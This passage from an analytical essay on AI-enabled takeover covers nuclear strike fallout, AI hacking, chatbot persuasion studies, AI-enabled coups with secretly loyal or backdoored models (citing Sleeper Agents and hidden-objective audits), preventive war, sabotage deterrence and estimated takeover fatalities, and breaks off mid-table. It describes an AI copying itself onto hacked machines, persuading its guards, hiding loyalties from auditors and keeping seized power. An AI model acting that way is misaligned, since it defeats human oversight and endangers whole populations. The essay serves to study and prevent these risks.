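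Fallout accounts for most of the difference between the estimates. To destroy a hardened silo with an inaccurate missile, an attacker needs a powerful warhead that explodes at ground level. The explosion throws up radioactive dust, and who dies from it depends on the wind. A more accurate missile can destroy the silo with a much smaller explosion, and Lieber and Press argued that highly accurate nuclear strikes could produce virtually no fallout. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* likewise describes an "accuracy revolution" and a "low-yield revolution" in nuclear weapons. Pimpale imagines warheads over a thousand times less powerful than those in the 1986 study, and guesses that a strike with them would kill tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them military personnel.

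No intercontinental missile is yet known to be accurate enough for this. The low estimate also depends on the attacker knowing exactly where every target is. If mobile launchers have left their garrisons and the attacker knows only roughly where they are, it may have to bombard whole areas with nuclear weapons. A strike on the enemy's capital would kill far more civilians and could leave nobody with the authority to surrender.

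The amount of fallout also depends on the number of silos attacked. The United States had about 1,000 missile silos in 1986 and has 450 now, so the same attack would probably cause less fallout today. China, by contrast, has built hundreds of new silos. A country that adds silos to protect its deterrent also gives an attacker more targets, so an attack could kill more of its own people.

All these figures assume that no retaliatory warheads reach the attacker's cities. If one submarine launched 100 warheads, and the defence fired two interceptors at each with a 55% chance of success per interceptor, about 20 warheads would land. If each killed 250,000 people in a large city, the attacker would lose 5 million citizens, after a strike that its planners might have expected to kill tens of thousands of foreign soldiers.

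## Cyber attack, persuasion and seizing institutions

Anyone who wants to rule a working country has a reason to avoid nuclear war. An actor might instead hack the computers a country depends on, persuade its people, or take over its government from within. All three routes could leave most cities and people unharmed.

### Breaking into computers

To control a country by hacking, an actor would have to break into many important systems at about the same time and keep control of them after their owners noticed. AI is making the break-ins much easier. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected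 algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check who sent them. An actor who alone knew how to exploit a weakness in it might read other governments' secrets or impersonate people they trust, depending on the weakness. That would be a great advantage but would not amount to control. British codebreakers read a large share of Germany's Enigma messages during the Second World War, and the Allies still needed years of fighting to win.

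The companies see no immediate threat to the public. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), their statement strongly suggests that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to these standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The move will not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded.

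An actor who found such a weakness could not count on being the only one to know about it. Two companies made such discoveries within months, and they warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

AI can also test new algorithms before the world relies on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital messages. Researchers found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack affected no system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms. Green is optimistic provided that AI does not defeat every mathematical problem that cryptographers could use instead.

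Most hackers do not need new mathematics. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost than before, but they exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical hacker could already get. A week later the agency warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The test had no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

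Defenders also use AI. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that it was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, the software at the core of most servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month.

Software companies are finding many more flaws than before, but at the start of November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them, according to Martin. However, nobody can count the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, and a would-be ruler would need those most.

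A stock of secret software flaws becomes less useful as other people find them. Suppose an attacker knows 100, and defenders discover and repair a tenth of those remaining each month. After a year, about 28 are left (100 × 0.9¹²). If better AI lets defenders repair three-tenths each month, about one is left. The attacker therefore has to strike early or keep finding new flaws faster than everyone else.

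In practice, repairs lag behind the discovery of software flaws, because someone has to write each repair and then every hospital and water company that uses the software has to install it. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw it exploited. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for a surge of AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

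An attack on this scale could do enormous damage, but the owners of the computers can disconnect and wipe them, then reinstall the software. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled 45,000 computers in about ten days. A government whose country had to recover everywhere at once might pay or make concessions to stop the attack, but it would be much less likely to accept permanent foreign rule. Hacking nuclear warning systems could also start the war that this route is supposed to avoid.

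Disconnecting may become harder. If AI runs the power grid and the engineers who could operate it by hand have retired, switching off a compromised system might be worse than leaving it on. The evidence so far comes from thieves, spies and saboteurs, and the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). We therefore know very little about how well a determined attempt to run a country by hacking would work.

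Even temporary access could be valuable to an AI system acting for itself, which could steal money and computing power or leave copies of itself on thousands of machines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. But hidden copies would not be enough to control people, because the AI would still need people or machines to act for it in the physical world.

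### Changing people's minds

An AI might persuade people to act for it. Bostrom includes social manipulation in his list of superpowers, and in many takeover stories an AI talks its guards into releasing it or wins a mass following. Researchers have now measured how well chatbots persuade people about politics.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments that tested 19 AI models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot about it for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. On average, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than people in a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced an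 estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

These are large effects for a nine-minute conversation. In a follow-up a month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. However, a 9.4-point shift does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, so a millionfold increase would add about 9.5 points if the trend continued. Training a model specifically to persuade could make a bigger difference. One such method made a small, publicly downloadable model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a leader in AI might not keep an advantage in persuasion for long. Telling a chatbot to use plenty of facts and evidence also worked well, although nearly 30% of the claims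 in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

People are harder to persuade about a choice they already care about. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump raised support for that candidate by 2–3 points out of 100, which is still more than political advertising usually achieves. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

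AI can already beat human experts at this kind of persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offered prizes of up to £1,000 to people who tried to be more persuasive than several leading models (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The debaters among them included four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
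|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This differs from takeover stories, in which an AI understands people well enough to talk almost anyone into obeying.

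Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, that measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to a chatbot. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Most of the increase came from people who already supported the cause, and the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An organiser could use AI to mobilise supporters, but signing a petition takes a few minutes and carries almost no risk, while people who help to overthrow a government may go to prison or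 die.

The participants in all these experiments were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

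The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation (0.36). The researchers estimate that in a vote on the question, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation by 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Participants were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

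The effect of persuasive chatbots on an election depends on how many voters talk to them. If a conversation moves 21% of the people who have one, but only one voter in 20 has one, the overall vote moves by about 1 point. Donald Trump won Wisconsin by less than 1 point in 2024, so this could still decide a close election. But the other side could use chatbots too, and the winner would hold an office with limited powers and face another election.

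An AI company could go further by making its assistant bring up politics more often, but people would probably notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the news media quickly reported it. Outsiders can also check for such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

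The experiments are least informative about attempts to influence one important person. An AI would not need to persuade the average voter if it could win over the engineer who guards it or an adviser the president trusts. It might talk to that person every day for years and use bribery, blackmail or impersonation as well as argument. No survey experiment tests anything like this, so the average shifts in opinion they measure cannot show that it would fail. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. Keeping control of a country would take much more than deceiving one person for a day, because a ruler would need generals, judges and millions of citizens to obey for years.

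### Taking over a government from within

Coups often fail because soldiers and officials refuse to obey the plotters. In March 1920 rebel soldiers installed Wolfgang Kapp as Germany's chancellor, but senior civil servants would not work for him, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within five days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

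Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. Davidson also discussed the argument at length with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power without much human help. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

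- A head of government or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. No soldier or official is then in a position to refuse an illegal order.
- The leaders of an AI company build systems that are secretly loyal to them. The army tests these systems, finds nothing wrong and puts them to use, and they later turn on the government. If AI helps to design its successors, it could pass the secret loyalty on to them.
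- A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. They use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons far better than anyone else can, until they are strong enough to take power.

A president could use the first method openly and with apparent legal authority, for example by presenting it as a way to save money. The second is more useful to a company, which has no army and would have to hide its plans from the government. The third could help either a president or a company, and could make the other two methods easier.

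A coup leader might not have to replace the whole army with machines. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so the plotters' main task is to make success look inevitable. A fairly small force of machines that could not change sides might be enough to convince everyone else that the coup will succeed. Officials are probably easier to replace than soldiers, because AI is much better at office work than at physical tasks, although armed drones don't need the physical skills that household robots still lack.

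Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained AI models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Staying secretly loyal to someone for years, in situations nobody had foreseen, would be much harder than responding to a date.

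Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model they had deliberately trained to have such an aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. A government that buys military AI without the right to inspect its training would be in much the same position as the fourth team.

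Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies forbid their systems from helping with a coup, enforce this rule even against their own executives, and check for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. They recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. For example, if the army's drones and the police's came from different companies, a plotter would have to corrupt both.

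Each safeguard has weaknesses. A company can train its AI to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. In a constitutional crisis, the AI might also have to judge which of two rival leaders is lawful. Sharing powerful AI with more groups makes exclusive control less likely but gives thieves and terrorists more chances to obtain it. Rules that bind company executives may be useless if a president can order the company to ignore them.

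It is also unclear how soon a leader could do without people. While humans still run the power stations, drive the lorries and repair the robots, they can strike, as German workers did in 1920. Starting to replace officials and soldiers would also warn everyone else, though people may not recognise the warning if each step looks like ordinary modernisation. An attempted human coup could also end in an AI takeover, because once the plotters had removed the people who might have stopped them, nobody would be left to check on the AI, and it could keep the power for itself.

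### From one country to the world

Even a successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country. A group that seized the United States would gain its nuclear weapons and leading AI companies, but would still face more than 190 other governments, several with nuclear weapons. It would have to disarm them or try to outgrow them economically. The coup could make this harder by driving away allies and skilled workers. But a ruler who did not answer to voters might take risks that an elected government would refuse.

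Secretly loyal AI could in principle capture many governments at once if they all bought it from the same supplier. A partial precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries over the years. The American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged the machines so that they could read the messages of its customers, who included both enemies and allies. They carried on for decades before the public learned the full story in 2020.

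AI that commanded armies or ran ministries would give its supplier far more power than Crypto AG's rigged encryption machines did. But the Soviet Union and China never bought those machines, because they distrusted the company's connections to the West. Today China makes its own advanced AI, and the governments most capable of resisting a world ruler have the strongest reasons not to let a foreign company's AI run their armed forces.

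## Why rivals might attack before losing

The governments most capable of resisting a world ruler might attack a rival country or its data centres while they still had the strength, if they expected its AI to leave them defenceless. Fear of domination could therefore cause a ruinous war even if nobody could actually dominate the world.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments don't agree in advance on the kind of settlement a war would produce. He imagined two people dividing $100. They can fight over it, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

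The same reasoning applies to two states disputing something worth 1. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b:

1. Fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.
2. A prefers a peaceful share x if x is greater than p − a.
3. B would keep 1 − x, which is better than fighting if x is less than p + b.
4. Every division between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both than war.

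If A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would make each side lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute, both prefer any deal that gives A between 60% and 80% of it. A more destructive war widens this range. The result assumes that leaders do not like gambling with their country's survival, which Fearon thinks is true of nearly all of them, with Hitler as a possible exception.

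Fearon considered three things that could stop rational governments from reaching such a deal: private information, stakes they cannot divide, and an inability to commit to keeping their promises.

Private information matters because governments have secrets and reasons to bluff. If both people in the example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 could give them both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew its forces were better than the Russians believed, but could not prove this without revealing how it planned to win.

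It may be even harder to judge a rival's AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is. Judging a rival's AI will get harder if companies keep their best models to themselves.

Governments can also misjudge a rival because their own information is wrong. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help prepare an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to intercept it before officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their story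 relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, repeats that judgement, but boarding a ship falls far short of war, and people caught the error in time. They might have less time in a worse crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI can speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb. A similar mistake about a data centre could make an ordinary project look like a bid for world domination.

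Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. A quarrel over which prince should be king of Spain led to war between France and Prussia in 1870, and the two candidates could not easily have shared the throne. But states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals could share control of the most powerful AI, even though it may look indivisible, or the winner could pay the others with part of the wealth the AI produced. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, lists both remedies. Payments work only if the winner keeps paying after it no longer has to.

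### When waiting means losing

Fearon explains preventive war by a rising state's inability to commit to future restraint. A declining state may attack even if it does not expect its rival to invade later, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

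AI could shift power far more suddenly. Suppose two states dispute resources that are worth 1 now and will be worth 10 later, once AI can make better use of them. One state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 5% chance if it waits until its rival has built a powerful AI. The winner of a war today would keep the resources for good.

1. Fighting now gives the declining state a 50% chance of winning 1 + 10 = 11. This is worth 5.5, minus the cost of the war.
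2. If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is everything now in dispute, which is worth 1.
3. Later, it would have a 5% chance of winning something worth 10, so its rival need offer it only about 0.5.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 1.5, ignoring the cost of a later war.

If the war's destruction reduces the declining state's payoff by 1, fighting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 1.5, so it attacks. If the reduction is 5, fighting is worth only 0.5, so it waits. The two options are equal when the reduction is 4. Enough expected destruction can therefore deter even a state that expects to lose nearly everything by staying at peace.

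In general, suppose the state's chance of winning falls from q₁ to q₂, and the stakes are worth v₁ now and v₂ later. The state gains by attacking now if the war would do it less damage than (q₁ − q₂)v₂ − (1 − q₁)v₁. In the example, this threshold is 0.45 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.

Both states would prefer to divide everything equally in peace, which would give each of them 5.5. But the rival would have to hand over half of the later stakes when it had a 95% chance of winning them in a war. Even if it sincerely intended to do so, its neighbour would still be relying on its goodwill.

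The calculation also depends on what leaders believe about AI. They may think the rival's project could fail to change the balance of power, which would leave their odds at 50%.

| Chance that the rival's AI shifts the odds to 5% | Most that waiting is worth | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 5.55 | War never pays |

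*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such an attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as finding that the risk is real "if people believe in powerful AI". It adds that telling leaders how much AI could change the world might help them prepare, but might also give them a reason to attack.

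According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may discourage leaders from taking a great risk to stop a danger that is still unclear, but it may also make them act early, for fear that they will not recognise their last chance. Leaders who were confident that their nuclear forces would survive would have less to fear from a rival's AI and less reason to attack it.

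### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A state could also attack only its rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect.

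"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It rejects two alternatives. It argues that a voluntary pause would probably fail, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check whether the others had stopped. It also argues that a national project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke the attack it was meant to make impossible. To make MAIM safer, the paper suggests building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each level of sabotage means, and letting rivals inspect projects so that they don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

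Sabotage can be tempting even to an actor that would not gain from an invasion. Suppose that, in the earlier example, wrecking the rival's project would keep the odds at 50%, which is again worth 4 to the attacker. If carrying out the sabotage meant a loss of 0.5, plus a 10% chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 20, the expected loss would be 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and the attacker would gain overall. If the chance of nuclear war was 20%, the expected loss would be 4.5, and the attacker would be worse off. In practice, sabotage might only delay the project, which would make it worth less than 4.

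In IAPS's analysis of MAIM, Oscar Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is to be true. He assumes the United States is in the lead, though the argument would also work with the roles reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
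| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. This is the outcome that could lead to a world war, though it need not.

China may not see the danger in time. Delaney says that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that current language models will lead to superintelligence, and that a sudden breakthrough could surprise them. But he adds that China has capable spies and that American AI companies probably could not keep them out. He also expects an intelligence explosion to last months or years, which would give China time to notice. If progress were much slower than that, the United States might never get far enough ahead to be worth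 attacking.

There is also no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could enlarge its data centres and automate its research a little at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot. China could also make its limits clearer by starting with minor sabotage and watching how the Americans responded.

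The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Data centres are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack that China meant as limited might look like the start of a larger one. If the United States had publicly promised to retaliate, its leaders would find it hard to do nothing. Delaney replies that starting small leaves time to negotiate, and that most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. He thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return.

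That reply assumes the crisis is only about AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would increase existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If the two countries were already fighting, attacks on each other's data centres would seem much less extraordinary. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States, though not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

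A country could also try to make its AI projects impossible to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and that rivals could attack it during construction. But protecting AI projects against spies and hackers might cost less than protecting them against missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage and cyber attacks stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

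Supporters of MAIM have a reason to want AI companies to be less secure than they could be, because weak security would let rivals see what a project was doing and disrupt it without bombs. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would make MAIM work better. But weak security would also make it easier for rivals or criminals to steal the AI.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when a nuclear first strike would benefit the attacker. Suppose the attacker has a probability π of disarming its enemy, loses I by striking, and would lose a further D if the enemy retaliated. The prize then has to be worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π. With I = 1 and D = 100, that is about 12 if π is 90%, and 102 if π is 50%. Both sides are safer waiting as long as each can retaliate.

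In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is risky because the loser cannot retaliate against a winner that dominates it completely, and everyone suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. But this assumes that AGI brings complete domination at once. Until the winner disarmed its rivals, they could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A country could also respond that way to the destruction of its data centres, which gives rivals a strong reason not to sabotage them.

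### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They took no position on whether superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argued that if it would, and if governments understand this, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

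That state would have to get past three obstacles. Its rivals might start a war to stop it. It might lose control of an AI that, by assumption, could defeat any army, including the state's own. And the few people in charge of the AI might use it to take over their own country. Even if the state had an 80% chance of getting past each obstacle, its chance of getting past all three would be only 0.8³, or 51%.

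Security creates a particular dilemma. If foreign spies can get into the project, they can steal its results and the lead disappears. If they cannot, their government has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- Rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they are not racing, and there is no need to race against them.
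- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given its need for chips, electricity and scientists.
- Rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

Even so, two governments might race because each expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The table uses their illustrative numbers to show what each combination of choices is worth to one state.

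| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, holding back has an expected value of 10t, and racing has an expected value of 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is therefore better whenever t is above one in nine, so the state needs very little trust in its rival to prefer it.

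This encouraging result depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a lone racer would gain little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. That situation is a prisoner's dilemma, which gives RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* its title. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared catastrophic risks to such models could create conditions for cooperation.

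Governments may not judge those risks as Katzke and Futerman do. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. Leaders who regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction would choose to build it. The argument is therefore strongest against people who are confident both that the prize is enormous and that their rivals are rational, and much weaker against a government that wants a modest economic lead.

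### Promises that a winner could not break

Countries usually keep treaties partly because others can punish them if they don't. A state that dominated the world would have no reason to fear sanctions or isolation, so *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that its earlier promises would be almost worthless. A useful treaty would have to stop any one state from becoming dominant, because it could not control what a dominant state did.

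The parties would then have to check that nobody was cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy. Inspection has worked best for weapons with those two properties. But a company can use the same chips to serve customers one month and train a new model the next, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect its other secrets. They admit this is speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector.

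Inspectors must also catch cheating early enough for others to respond. If a secret project needed six months to get decisively ahead, monthly inspections would leave plenty of time. If AI made its research ten times faster, the project would need about 18 days, and the inspectors might arrive too late. Openness can even increase the danger, because a government might learn that its rival is further ahead than it thought.

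The first attempt to put a revolutionary weapon under international control failed because neither side would risk being defenceless by trusting the other. In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and objected that it would have no veto over punishments for violations.

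States can sometimes avoid this problem by sharing power instead of promising to use it kindly. Fearon points out that in earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to give them less reason to attack. A leader in AI could share chips or models. In the earlier example, if sharing kept the weaker state's odds at 40% instead of 5%, war would be worthwhile only if its losses from fighting were less than 0.1 × 10 − 0.5, or 0.5. Theft could have the same effect without anyone's agreement. But shared technology is also easier for terrorists to obtain, and the leader would give up the advantage it had worked for.

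A less demanding option is for the leader to show that it does not want to dominate anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that this could help the United States avoid a preventive war, and that partial reassurance may be enough. In the table of beliefs above, halving the fear of a shift in power, from 100% to 50%, lowers the break-even cost of war from 4 to 1.75. Other proposals aim to make losing the race less disastrous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the United States more resilient whoever leads. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of sabotage.

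The leader could also try to build its promise into the AI. Delaney considers a rule that an American AI must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build another AI without the rule. Such an AI could still enforce the promise when no other country could. But China would need to see how the Americans had trained it and be sure that they could not retrain it, and the United States might refuse to accept such a strict limit on itself.

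The most ambitious solution is a single project under joint control. Either partner might try to seize the AI just before it became decisive, so each would need a way to shut it down, similar to the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues mention as one way to stabilise MAIM. Even if the joint project worked, the United States and China would together have the power that each had feared the other would gain. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and little hope of competing in AI, so it would have good reason to attack a project that left it out.

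## What a takeover would destroy

If no rival attacks in time and an attempt to control the world succeeds, what survives depends on how much violence the winner needed and whether it has any reason to keep people alive afterwards. The winner, whether an AI system or a human ruler, might no longer need human workers.

### How many people might die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He counts it as extinction if the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent.

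His estimate has three parts:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Violence during the takeover | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| Industrial expansion afterwards | 15% | 30% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

We can roughly rebuild his totals from these parts, if we treat the causes as independent:

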